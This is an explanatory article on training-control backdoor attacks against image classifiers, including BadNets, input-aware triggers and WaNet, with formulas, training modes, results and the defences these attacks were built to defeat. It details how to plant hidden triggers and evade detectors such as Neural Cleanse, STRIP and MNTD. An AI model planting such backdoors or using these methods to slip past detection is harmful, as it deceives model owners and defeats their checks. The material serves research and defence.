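# Backdoor Attacks That Change the Training Process: Input-Aware Triggers, Blind Backdoors and LIRA

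## What is a backdoor, and who is in a position to plant one?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a feature or alteration that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. For example, a traffic-sign reader with a backdoor can identify other signs correctly but report any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a sign reader in *BadNets*, and later researchers have used their attack as the baseline.

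The simplest way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training examples or their labels, and the victim's ordinary training then implants the backdoor. Some attacks, as published, also change the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are), the training loop, or the code that runs it. These are training-control attacks.

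Much of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, define the backdoor by two conditions on the same f. With T(x) for the image after the attacker has applied the trigger, and c(y) for the label that the attacker wants, they are

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = c(y)

for every clean image x with true label y. The first condition is what keeps the backdoor out of sight, since an owner who tests the model on clean images gets a normal score. The function c sets the attacker's aim. In an all-to-one attack c(y) is the same label for every image, so anything with the trigger becomes, say, an airplane. In an all-to-all attack c(y) = y + 1: each class moves to the next one, and the last goes round to the first. The all-to-all version demands more of the model, which has to recognise the true class and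 the trigger together.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a small perturbation that someone computes to make a finished model misread an input. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, stress that the adversarial attacker doesn't change the model and can only exploit the weaknesses it already has. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger freely and then makes the model respond to it.

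### Training and its two scores

Training sets the model's parameters, which can number in the millions in an image network. For each example, the loss measures how far the model's output is from the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training program then computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over batches of examples until the loss stops falling.

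On a poisoned training set, as Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it out, the total loss has two parts:

total = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(T(x)), c(y)) over the triggered images

Gradient steps lower the total loss, so the model learns both the main task and the backdoor, provided it has spare capacity for the backdoor. Someone who supplies data can choose some of the terms summed in that loss, while someone who controls training can choose the loss function itself.

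Two scores measure how well the attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly, and the attacker wants it to match that of a model without a backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the second test because, with ten equally common classes, a model without a backdoor would score about 10 percent by labeling those images correctly. Even with this exclusion, such a model can still score above zero. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that models trained on clean data gave the target label to up to 8 percent of triggered images.

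Researchers often use four public image sets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 43 classes of sign and about 39,000 training images, which researchers commonly resize to 32 pixels square. *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) also used Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of the ImageNet photograph collection. These are small pictures and small problems, so a 100 percent success rate on them may not carry over to larger ones.

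### BadNets, the baseline

The trigger in BadNets is a fixed patch, the same pixels in the same place on each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write it as a mask m and a pattern p:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image; where it is 0, the image is unchanged; and values in between blend the two. A nine-pixel patch covers just over 1 percent of an MNIST image.

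In an all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10 with "airplane" as the target class and 10 percent of the data poisoned, the attacker draws 5,000 of the 50,000 training images at random, stamps the patch on them and labels them all "airplane". Each class has 5,000 images, so about 500 of those drawn were already airplanes and only about 4,500 labels change. The training set now contains 45,000 clean images and 5,000 triggered ones, and the airplane class has grown from 5,000 images to about 9,500, which anyone who counted the labels would notice.

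This is the replacement version, which later papers usually describe. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies and left the originals in place, which in the example gives 55,000 images, 9.1 percent of them triggered. How poisoned images are counted matters when comparing papers, because "5 percent poisoned" may refer to the whole set or to a single class. For Tran and colleagues it meant 5 percent of one CIFAR-10 class, which is 250 images, or half a percent of the full training set. In their main tests, those 250 images produced attack success rates from 74 to nearly 100 percent, and 500 images brought every rate to about 90 percent or higher. An attack can therefore succeed with much less than the customary 10 percent.

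On MNIST, Gu and colleagues tested all 90 attacks that make a model label triggered images of one digit as another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a model trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09 percent of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. In the all-to-all attack, which relabels triggered images of every digit, that figure was 0.56 percent. In a traffic-sign test, the model classified more than 90 percent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

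### Who can change what

A data supplier has the least control over training. It may be a volunteer contributor to a public dataset, or the owner of a web page that a data collector copies. The supplier can alter the examples and sometimes the labels, but cannot change the loss function or edit the trained parameters, and the victim keeps the poisoned data and can search it. Papers differ on how much the supplier knows. Tran and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data, the network's design and the training algorithm, while other researchers assume an attacker who does not even know the design.

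Someone who contributes training code can also plant a backdoor. Most people who train models build on frameworks and packages that other people wrote, and few audit all of that code. Code poisoning means inserting malicious code into this software. In their review, Gao and colleagues call this the weakest assumption about an attacker, because the attacker has no access to the victim's data or model design, and they add that it could affect the largest number of victims. The malicious code, however, runs on the victim's machine, where it can access the data, the model and the loss.

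A hired trainer has access to nearly everything. The customer sends data and a network design, and gets trained parameters back. In the setting Guo and colleagues call full control, the trainer can poison the data, choose the training settings and replace the loss with one written for the attack. Gu and colleagues even let this attacker set parameters by hand. The model must still use the design the customer asked for and pass a test on clean images that the customer has held back.

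The publisher of a ready-made model has the same freedom and usually chooses the design as well, but can't see what happens to the model after somebody downloads it. The new owner may retrain part of it for another task, which can weaken the backdoor. Gu and colleagues simulated this by retraining their model for American traffic signs on Swedish ones. It then scored 74.9 percent on clean signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger. The backdoor still lowered accuracy, but this was a much weaker effect than the original one, which made the model mistake one sign for another.

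The review by Gao and colleagues adds two more opportunities for an attacker, joint training by many participants and tampering with a model already in use. The attacks in the table below need neither. The input-aware attack computes a separate trigger for each image, WaNet slightly bends the whole image, and LIRA learns its trigger, whereas most earlier attackers drew theirs by hand. According to *attack.LIRA*, the documentation in BackdoorBench, a public software library for testing backdoors, LIRA first trains a trigger generator (a small neural network that produces a trigger for each input) together with the classifier, then freezes the generator and trains the classifier alone. Blind attacks are inserted through the code that computes the loss, and are called blind because the attacker sees neither the data nor the model.

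| Attack | Position of the attacker | What the published method changes | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Hired trainer or publisher | Images and labels; in some runs also step size and batch size | One fixed patch |
| Input-aware | Trainer who hands over a finished model | Images, labels and loss; trains a trigger generator alongside the classifier | Computed from each image |
| WaNet | Trainer who hands over a finished model | Images and labels, under an ordinary loss | One fixed warp of the whole image |
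| LIRA | Third party who supplies the model | The training procedure, in two stages | Learned by a generator |
| Blind | Contributor of training code | The code that computes the loss | Set in the attacker's code |

The second and third columns do not always match. BadNets assumes an attacker who can change anything about training, but its method only poisons the data and adjusts ordinary settings where training would not otherwise converge. WaNet also states that the attacker has total control over training, but its formulas describe a changed set of images and labels. A trigger that varies from image to image does not prove that the attacker needed to control the training loop either. *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* (2021) plants such triggers by modifying only training samples, and presents this as an advantage over attacks that require a special loss or model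 structure.

### How the early defences catch a fixed trigger

What a defender can do depends on what the attacker's position leaves in the defender's hands. A victim of a data supplier still has the training set, and spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, uses it. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and then takes one class at a time. For each image in the class, the method reads off the latent representation R(x), the values in one of the model's inner layers, and subtracts the class average. It finds the direction v along which these vectors vary most (the top singular vector, in the language of linear algebra) and scores each image:

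score(x) = ((R(x) − average) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model from scratch. The method works because the patch is the only thing that connects a stamped truck to the airplane label. Training amplifies that signal in the model's inner layers until the stamped images form a cluster separate from the real airplanes. Tran and colleagues found no such cluster in the raw pixels.

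The method's proof requires a squared distance of at least 6σ²/ε between the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, where σ² bounds the variance within each group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share, so a smaller share needs a wider gap. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, at most 7 of 500 poisoned images remained after the removal, and when there were 250, between 0 and 57 remained. After retraining, the attack success rate was within a percentage point of that of a model trained on clean data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) builds on the method for models of program code. The method doesn't help a customer who receives only a finished model, so Nguyen and Tran leave such defences out of both their papers.

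That customer can examine the model itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the thought that a fixed trigger is a shortcut. If one small patch turns every image into an airplane, then the smallest change that turns every image into an airplane can be no larger than that patch. For an honest label the smallest such change should be far bigger. So for each label t the defender searches for a mask and pattern that minimise

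L(f(T(x)), t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term pushes the images towards label t, the second keeps the mask small (|m| is the sum of its values), and λ sets the balance. The search yields one candidate trigger per label, and the defender then looks for a label whose candidate is abnormally small.

"Abnormally" is defined by an anomaly index, which is a candidate's distance from the median size divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The test flags a label if its candidate is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. In an invented example, nine labels of a ten-label model have candidates of 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120 pixels, and the tenth has one of 12 pixels. The median is 97.5 and the median distance from it is 12.5, so the tenth label has an index of 85.5 / 18.5, or about 4.6, and is flagged. The label with the 80-pixel candidate has an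 index of only about 0.9.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, all six models with backdoors had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. On MNIST, the search recovered a trigger of size 12 in the same corner as the real one, which had size 16. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. A known cause of these false alarms is that clean models can have universal perturbations, single patterns that make them misclassify most images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a case on CIFAR-10 where Neural Cleanse reconstructed a near-perfect "trigger" resembling an airplane for a class that nobody had poisoned.

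The method assumes that most labels are clean, that the trigger is small, and that a single mask and pattern works on every image. It remains a standard test for new attacks, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses it.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tries to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger or even deciding whether there is one. It builds on an observation from BadNets that triggered images activate neurons which stay silent for clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, ranks the neurons of a late layer by average activity and deletes them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. The first deletions change nothing because they hit neurons that no input uses. The next ones remove the backdoor's neurons, and the attack success rate collapses. Clean accuracy falls only after that. When deletion stopped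 at a 4 percent loss of accuracy, it alone cut the attack success rate from 99 to 0 percent on faces, from 77 to 13 percent on speech, and from 98 to 35 percent on traffic signs.

Pruning assumes that the backdoor uses spare neurons, but Liu and colleagues themselves designed an attack that uses the same neurons for clean and triggered behaviour. They therefore added a short round of retraining on clean data after pruning, and called the combination Fine-Pruning. In some cases it reduced the attack's success rate to 0 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues, however, found that Fine-Pruning quickly damaged their GTSRB model's ordinary performance.

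A model already in service offers another chance, since the defender can watch the inputs arrive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming image with a number of other images, 100 in the main tests, and look at the predictions. A clean handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0 gives all sorts of answers. An 8 with the trigger on it, in a model whose target label is 7, keeps coming out as 7. STRIP measures this with entropy, a standard gauge of uncertainty:

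H = −(1/N) Σ Σ q · log₂ q

Here q is the probability that the model gives to a class, the inner sum runs over the classes, and the outer sum runs over the N blended images. With ten classes, H ranges from 0, when the model puts all the probability on one class for every blend, to about 3.3, when it gives every class the same probability. An image with low entropy is suspect. The formula averages the uncertainty within each prediction. It does not count how often the predicted label changes from blend to blend, although the paper's explanation relies on those changes.

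The defender sets the cut-off from clean images alone, for instance so that it wrongly rejects 1 percent of them. At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85 percent of triggered images for one MNIST trigger and none for another, and none on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. It also caught a translucent cartoon cat spread over the entire picture, the kind of large trigger that can slip past Neural Cleanse. STRIP relies on the trigger working regardless of the image beneath it. The STRIP paper concedes that the method appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes, at least when the defender has no triggered samples to study. *MISA* (2021) reported that STRIP could fail against other triggers too. In some models, the blended images no longer set off the backdoor, and the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them.

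Grad-CAM began as a general tool for explaining image classifiers. It weights the feature maps of a late layer by how strongly the score for a given class responds to each of them, then adds them up into a heatmap over the image. When a model classifies a clean image as "stop sign", one would expect the heatmap to highlight the sign. When Nguyen and Tran ran Grad-CAM in 2020 on GTSRB images with triggers from BadNets and two later attacks, it highlighted the trigger patch. This kind of inspection relies on the trigger occupying a particular spot and largely determining the label by itself.

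Several defences of the period add a quick check. After finding a candidate trigger, by search or by heatmap, the defender pastes it onto other clean images and sees whether their labels change too. A fixed patch passes this test every time, because the attacker trained it to work on every image. In the input-aware paper, Nguyen and Tran call the universal trigger an Achilles heel and replace it with a trigger that works on one image and fails on the next. Neural Cleanse then has no small universal mask to find, and blending in another picture, as STRIP does, breaks the match between image and trigger. WaNet keeps a universal trigger but avoids using a patch. It applies the same warp to all images, and because the warp moves pixels across the entire picture, there is no patch to reconstruct or paste elsewhere. Fine-Pruning doesn't rely on the trigger being universal or a patch, so changing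 the trigger from image to image doesn't defeat it unless the backdoor also shares neurons with the model's ordinary work.

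## How do input-aware attacks and WaNet train a model to ignore the wrong trigger?

For a trigger to work only on the image it was made for, the attacker needs a way to make a new trigger for every image. The model also has to learn to reject triggers made for other images, which ordinary poisoning does not teach it. Trigger generators came slightly before the input-aware attack. In March 2020, *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues) described the Backdoor Generating Network (BaN), a trigger generator trained jointly with the classifier.

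### The Backdoor Generating Network

The BaN turns a list of random numbers into a small square patch, which the attacker pastes onto an image at a position picked at random from a short list. In each round of training, the classifier labels a batch of clean images, and the usual loss measures its errors. The BaN then makes a batch of patches, the attacker pastes them onto images, and a backdoor loss measures how far the classifier's answers are from the target label. The training program adjusts the classifier to lower the sum of the two losses, and the BaN to lower the backdoor loss alone. The BaN therefore comes to make patches that the classifier recognises easily, while the classifier gets better at recognising them.

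Salem and colleagues took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Those two networks are trained against each other, but the BaN and its classifier are both trained to lower the same backdoor loss.

The attack worked on almost every triggered test image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With a single target label, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.4 percent, the same as for a model without a backdoor. A variant called c-BaN also takes the target label as an input, so one generator can make separate triggers for different labels, such as "airplane" and "cat".

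On MNIST, however, the patches looked much the same. Salem and colleagues had expected this, because a single good patch can lower the backdoor loss and no other term in the loss rewards variety. They got visibly different patches by ending the generator with a dropout layer, which switches off some values at random. This did not reduce accuracy or attack success.

The BaN also generates each patch without using the image it will go on, so a patch cut from one picture works on any other. Defenders rely on this property when they paste a candidate trigger onto fresh images. Neural Cleanse still failed to flag the models, but the researchers had given every label a backdoor in that test, so no single label stood out. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Neural Cleanse would perform against a BaN with a single target label. Grad-CAM heatmaps did highlight the patches.

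MNTD, a detector trained on hundreds of example models to tell clean ones from tampered ones, recognised most of the models as tampered. Salem and colleagues then trained c-BaN to evade a detector of the same kind as well, and almost every copy of MNTD missed the resulting model. This requires control of the loss, but the basic attack can work without it. Using triggers from generators they had already trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers planted a fully working backdoor in an MNIST model by data poisoning alone.

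### A trigger computed from the image

In the input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran, the generator g takes the image x itself as input and returns a trigger g(x), which consists of a mask m and a pattern p. The attacker blends the trigger into x with the same formula as in BadNets to produce the image B(x, g(x)).

Making the trigger depend on the image isn't enough, since a generator could read the image and still return the same pattern every time. Nguyen and Tran therefore call an attack "strict" only if it meets two further conditions for any two different images xᵢ and xⱼ:

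‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > ε

f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ

The double bars denote the distance between two images or two triggers, and ε is a fixed positive number. The upper condition, diversity, requires different images to have different triggers. The lower condition, non-reusability, requires the classifier to still give xᵢ its correct label yᵢ when the attacker puts the trigger made for xⱼ on it.

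The generator is an encoder-decoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of values and expands these into a pattern the size of the image. Nguyen and Tran use two such networks, one for the pattern and one for the mask. They train the mask network for 25 passes through the data and then freeze it, which they found kept the rest of the training stable. They then train the pattern network and the classifier together for about 600 passes.

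Each time an image comes up in training, the program picks one of three modes at random. The table gives the paper's probability for each mode and the expected number of images in a batch of 128.

| Mode | What the classifier receives | Label | Probability | Images in a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The image x | True label y | 0.8 | About 102 |
| Attack | x with its own trigger, g(x) | Attacker's label c | 0.1 | About 13 |
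| Cross-trigger | x with the trigger of another image, g(x′) | True label y | 0.1 | About 13 |

The exact numbers vary by three or four from batch to batch because the mode is drawn separately for each image. Suppose the target label is "airplane" and the batch contains a picture of a cat. In attack mode, the cat carries the pattern that the generator made for it, and the training label is "airplane". In cross-trigger mode, the cat carries a pattern made for another image, such as a truck, and the label stays "cat". The classification loss is ordinary cross-entropy in all three modes, summed over the batch.

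A classifier that can detect a trigger but can't match it to the image it was made for would have to split its predictions. About 13 of the 26 triggered images in the batch are labeled "airplane" and 13 keep their true label, so it would do best by giving each of the two possible labels half its probability. Its loss would then be ln 2, or about 0.69, on every triggered image. It can reduce this part of the loss only by comparing the pattern with the image underneath, and gradient descent pushes it to do that. With BadNets, the presence of the patch determines the label, so the classifier doesn't need to make this comparison.

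### Keeping the triggers different

The cross-trigger mode makes sense only if the generator's patterns differ, and the BaN had shown that they may not. Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss, computed on the image x and a second image x′ picked at random:

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

If two images are 10 apart and their triggers are 5 apart, the diversity loss is 2. If the triggers are only 0.5 apart, the loss is 20, and it grows without limit as the triggers become identical. Keeping the loss below 1/ε for a pair of images is the same as meeting the diversity condition for that pair. Training lowers the loss on the pairs it samples, so it encourages the condition but doesn't guarantee it for all pairs.

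Both networks learn from the sum of the classification loss and the diversity loss, weighted equally in the published experiments. The diversity loss depends only on the images and triggers, so the classifier in effect learns from the classification loss alone. The generator learns from both losses, so its patterns have to activate the backdoor on the image they were generated for, not activate it on other images, and differ from one another.

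### Results of the input-aware attack

Nguyen and Tran tested on images that they had not used to train either network. Cross-trigger accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when they carry another image's trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Aim | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
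| MNIST | All-to-one | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| GTSRB | All-to-one | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |
| MNIST | All-to-all | 99.46 | 98.47 | 94.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-all | 94.49 | 93.16 | 89.40 |
| GTSRB | All-to-all | 98.93 | 98.13 | 94.29 |

The all-to-one attacks succeeded almost every time, and according to the paper the models matched clean ones on ordinary images. The results were weakest for images carrying a trigger made for a different image. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassifies 11.84 percent of these images, more than twice the 5.35 percent for clean images. The error rate includes all wrong labels, so it doesn't show how many images received the attacker's label. Still, the claim that a trigger is useless on any other image holds for most images but not all.

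The all-to-all attack also depends on the model recognising the true class, so its success rate is roughly limited by clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 94.49 percent and attack success is 93.16 percent, so the trigger itself seems to fail very rarely.

### What happens without each part

Nguyen and Tran retrained the CIFAR-10 model without the cross-trigger mode. Clean accuracy and attack success stayed the same, but cross-trigger accuracy fell to about 10 percent. This would be expected if every borrowed trigger worked, because the model would label every image an airplane and about a tenth of them were airplanes. The triggers still differed from image to image, but any of them activated the backdoor on any image. Neural Cleanse detected this model with an anomaly index of 9.43, against a threshold of 2. Varying the triggers was therefore not enough to evade Neural Cleanse here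 without also training the model to reject mismatched triggers.

Without the diversity loss, training failed. The generator produced the same pattern for every image, so the attack mode and the cross-trigger mode required different labels for the same input. Clean accuracy, attack success and cross-trigger accuracy all stayed at 10 percent, chance level for ten classes. The paper attributes the failure to this contradiction. That can't be the whole explanation, since the contradiction affects only a fifth of the training examples and a classifier could in principle have learned the rest. Removing the cross-trigger mode as well made training work again and produced an ordinary BadNets-style model.

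They also varied the two probabilities between 0.025 and 0.5. More cross-trigger examples raised cross-trigger accuracy from 80 to 93 percent. More attack examples brought the attack success rate close to 100 percent and also raised cross-trigger accuracy, which they hadn't expected. The method doesn't seem to depend on one particular choice of settings.

### The authors' defence tests

Neural Cleanse gave the full input-aware models scores below its detection threshold on all three datasets. Under STRIP, the predictions for triggered images became as uncertain as those for clean ones. Fine-Pruning deleted neurons but never removed the backdoor while preserving clean accuracy.

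At a referee's request, Nguyen and Tran also tested a repair method called mode connectivity. The defender takes two tampered models, uses a few clean images to train a path of intermediate models between them, and picks a model along the path, hoping it has lost the backdoor. A successful repair would make the attack fail often while keeping errors on clean images rare. On CIFAR-10, the attack's failure rate stayed close to the error rate on clean images. The largest gap was 20 percentage points, with 2,500 clean images.

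Blurring the image didn't help against the all-to-one attack either. A strong blur cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.65 to 35.24 percent but left attack success at 99.67 percent. This result is hard to interpret because, at such low clean accuracy, the model might have assigned some blurred images to the target label even without a trigger. In the all-to-all attack, the same blur lowered both clean accuracy and attack success to about 35 percent.

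Grad-CAM heatmaps spread over the image instead of concentrating on a patch. Nguyen and Tran explain that the model must match the trigger with the image, so both are equally important to the prediction.

All of these defences predate the attack, and the attack's designers chose and ran them. The tests support the reasoning about universal triggers, but they can't show how well the attack works against a defender who knows about it.

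### Visible patterns and a referee's objection

Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that their trigger patterns look unnatural, and they hoped to make them more realistic and harder for people to see. In the published reviews, one referee called the added pattern "very visible". The referee's deeper objection was that adversarial examples already give every image its own misleading perturbation, without any tampering with the model. Nguyen and Tran concede in the paper that dynamic triggers are hard to tell apart from adversarial noise. Because a backdoor attacker has far more power than someone who only perturbs inputs, the referee expected a stronger result, and remained unconvinced after they replied.

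A partial answer is that the attacker has less work to do after training. Someone who computes adversarial examples usually has to search for a new one for each image. The input-aware attacker runs each image through the generator once, and Nguyen and Tran could produce both the mask and the pattern for a CIFAR-10 image in less than 3 milliseconds. The success rate is also close to 100 percent by design. But this doesn't answer the objection about visibility, because anyone who looked at the inputs would probably notice something wrong. In a later revision of their paper, Salem and colleagues add that the scattered patterns are less practical in the physical world than their own square patches, which an attacker can print and stick on an object.

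### WaNet: moving pixels instead of adding them

Nguyen and Tran designed their next attack, WaNet, to be harder to see. They reasoned that people readily spot something that doesn't belong in a picture but often miss a slight bend in the picture itself. A neural network can detect the bend. WaNet therefore shifts the existing pixels instead of adding a pattern.

The shift follows a warping field M, which lists a small horizontal and vertical offset for every position in the image. If the offset at (10, 12) is (0.3, −0.2), the program fills in that pixel by looking up the original image at (10.3, 11.8). That point falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones, giving closer pixels more weight. Here 56 percent of the value comes from the pixel at (10, 12), 24 percent from (11, 12), and the remaining 20 percent from (10, 11) and (11, 11) together.

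The attacker lays a coarse grid over the image, 4 by 4 points in the main experiments, draws a random offset for each point, and rescales the offsets so that their average size matches a chosen strength. Interpolation fills in the offsets between the grid points so that they change gradually, since independent random offsets at every position would make the image look ragged. A final step keeps the program from reading outside the image, which would leave suspicious black edges. The attacker generates the field M once and applies it to every image, in training and afterwards.

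Nguyen and Tran reject simpler distortions, such as rotation or a change of perspective, because cameras produce them all the time. A clean photograph taken from a slightly different angle could look like a triggered one and set off the backdoor by accident.

WaNet's trigger is a single fixed transformation, with the same M for all images, but its effect on the pixel values differs from image to image. The blending changes nothing in an area of even colour and a good deal along an edge. This may be why some later researchers count WaNet among the attacks with sample-specific triggers.

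### Why plain training learned the wrong thing

Nguyen and Tran tried planting this backdoor in the obvious way, by warping a tenth of the training images, giving them the attacker's label, and training as usual. The resulting models had high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, but Neural Cleanse detected them.

The reconstructed triggers showed that the classifier had learned some pixel-level by-product of warping, which a few well-placed dots could imitate. For a clean CIFAR-10 model, the smallest pattern that got every picture classified as an airplane was large and looked rather like an airplane. For the model with the plain WaNet backdoor, it was a handful of scattered points. The blending of neighbouring pixels is a likely source of such traces, though the paper doesn't identify them. A model can therefore pass both standard tests without learning the warp itself, because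 every warped image in those tests carries the same traces.

The remedy is a third mode of training, the noise mode, alongside the clean and attack modes. The program adds random noise to the warping field, applies the disturbed field to an image, and keeps the image's correct label:

Clean: x, with label y

Attack: W(x, M), with label c(y)

Noise: W(x, M + random noise), with label y

Here W(x, M) is the image x after warping with the field M. The paper describes the noise as Gaussian, but in its formula each value is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The attack mode has a probability of 0.1 and the noise mode 0.2, so a batch of 128 contains about 13 images with the true warp, 26 with a disturbed warp and 90 clean ones.

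Noise-mode images go through the same resampling, so they probably have similar pixel-level traces. Only one in three images with these traces has the attacker's label, so a classifier must learn to distinguish M from the disturbed versions to do better than it could from the traces alone. When Nguyen and Tran trained with the noise mode, the pattern Neural Cleanse found for "airplane" was again large and resembled the one from a clean model.

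### Results and the human inspection test

The eight CelebA classes are combinations of three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, smiling, mouth slightly open). Noise-mode accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a randomly disturbed warp. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the success rate of the all-to-all attack, and the other columns are for the all-to-one attack.

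| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Noise-mode accuracy | All-to-all success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 | 95.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 | 93.36 |
| GTSRB | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 | 98.31 |
| CelebA | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 | 78.58 |

On CIFAR-10, a disturbed warp lowers WaNet's accuracy by 0.6 points, whereas a trigger made for another image lowered the input-aware model's accuracy by more than 6. The comparison somewhat favors WaNet, because its disturbed warps are rough, with noise that differs from pixel to pixel, while the true warp is smooth. If the test fields were generated the same way as the training fields, high accuracy shows that the model ignores rough disturbances of the warping field M, but not how it would respond to a different smooth warp.

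The attack worked about equally well with different warping fields. Eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different random warp, had an average attack success rate of 99.40 percent, with a spread of 0.21 points. The backdoor also worked on photographs of a screen. When the researchers displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images and photographed them with a phone, the model classified 98 percent of the clean images correctly and gave 96 percent of the warped ones the attacker's label.

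To test whether people could see the warp, Nguyen and Tran took 25 traffic-sign images, made a triggered copy of each, and asked 40 people which of the 50 pictures were genuine. They repeated this for four older triggers: a patch, a blended-in image, a pattern of stripes and an artificial reflection. The participants learned beforehand how each attack worked and what to look for. They gave wrong answers on 28 percent of the WaNet set, compared with at most 7.7 percent for the older triggers. For the warped pictures alone, the error rate was 38.6 percent.

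Participants identified 61.4 percent of the warped signs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title. Traffic signs may be a difficult test for WaNet because their shapes are so regular. The warped images that participants recognized most often were a circular sign that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. But the participants knew what to look for, and an ordinary user would probably notice much less. The comparison left out the input-aware attack, so there is no figure for how much WaNet improved on it.

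In Nguyen and Tran's own tests, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning all failed against WaNet, and Grad-CAM heatmaps looked like those from a clean model. In an appendix, they also tested spectral signatures on 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, and the scores of the two groups overlapped completely. They suggest that a few dominant neurons produce the usual signature and that WaNet's backdoor has no such neurons.

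*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks by the traces they leave in the image, the latent representation and the model's parameters. WaNet again worked well on CIFAR-10, with 93.4 percent clean accuracy and 98.5 percent attack success when 5 percent of the data carried the trigger. Its visible changes were among the smallest, but the family of attacks it belongs to left mixed traces in the latent representation and mixed to high ones in the parameters.

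### The price of the extra modes

Both attacks train partly on examples that don't directly strengthen the backdoor, and this can weaken it. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), which used WaNet models to test a defence, reports that the noise mode significantly reduced the attack's effectiveness on ImageNet, whose photographs are far larger than CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers therefore trained their WaNet models for ImageNet without that mode. Such models lack the part of the method meant to hide them from Neural Cleanse, so results against them don't carry over to the full attack.

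The noise mode can still be used with large images, however. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies all three modes, in the original proportions, to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 96 percent of triggered images from classes used in training and 90 percent of those from other classes. CLIP's extensive earlier training may make it easier to learn the difference between a warp and a near miss, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

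WaNet and the input-aware attack seem to reduce clean accuracy less than some tables suggest. BackdoorBench lists lower clean accuracy for them than for most other attacks, but Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, traced this to shortened training runs that kept the learning-rate schedule of the much longer original runs.

### Near misses with correct labels

The input-aware attack uses a conspicuous trigger pattern that changes with every image, while WaNet uses a faint distortion that stays the same. Both also train the classifier on images that carry something close to the real trigger but keep their correct labels. These examples narrow what the classifier responds to. Without them, it will respond to the easiest feature that separates triggered images from clean ones, which is usually broader than the trigger the attacker had in mind.

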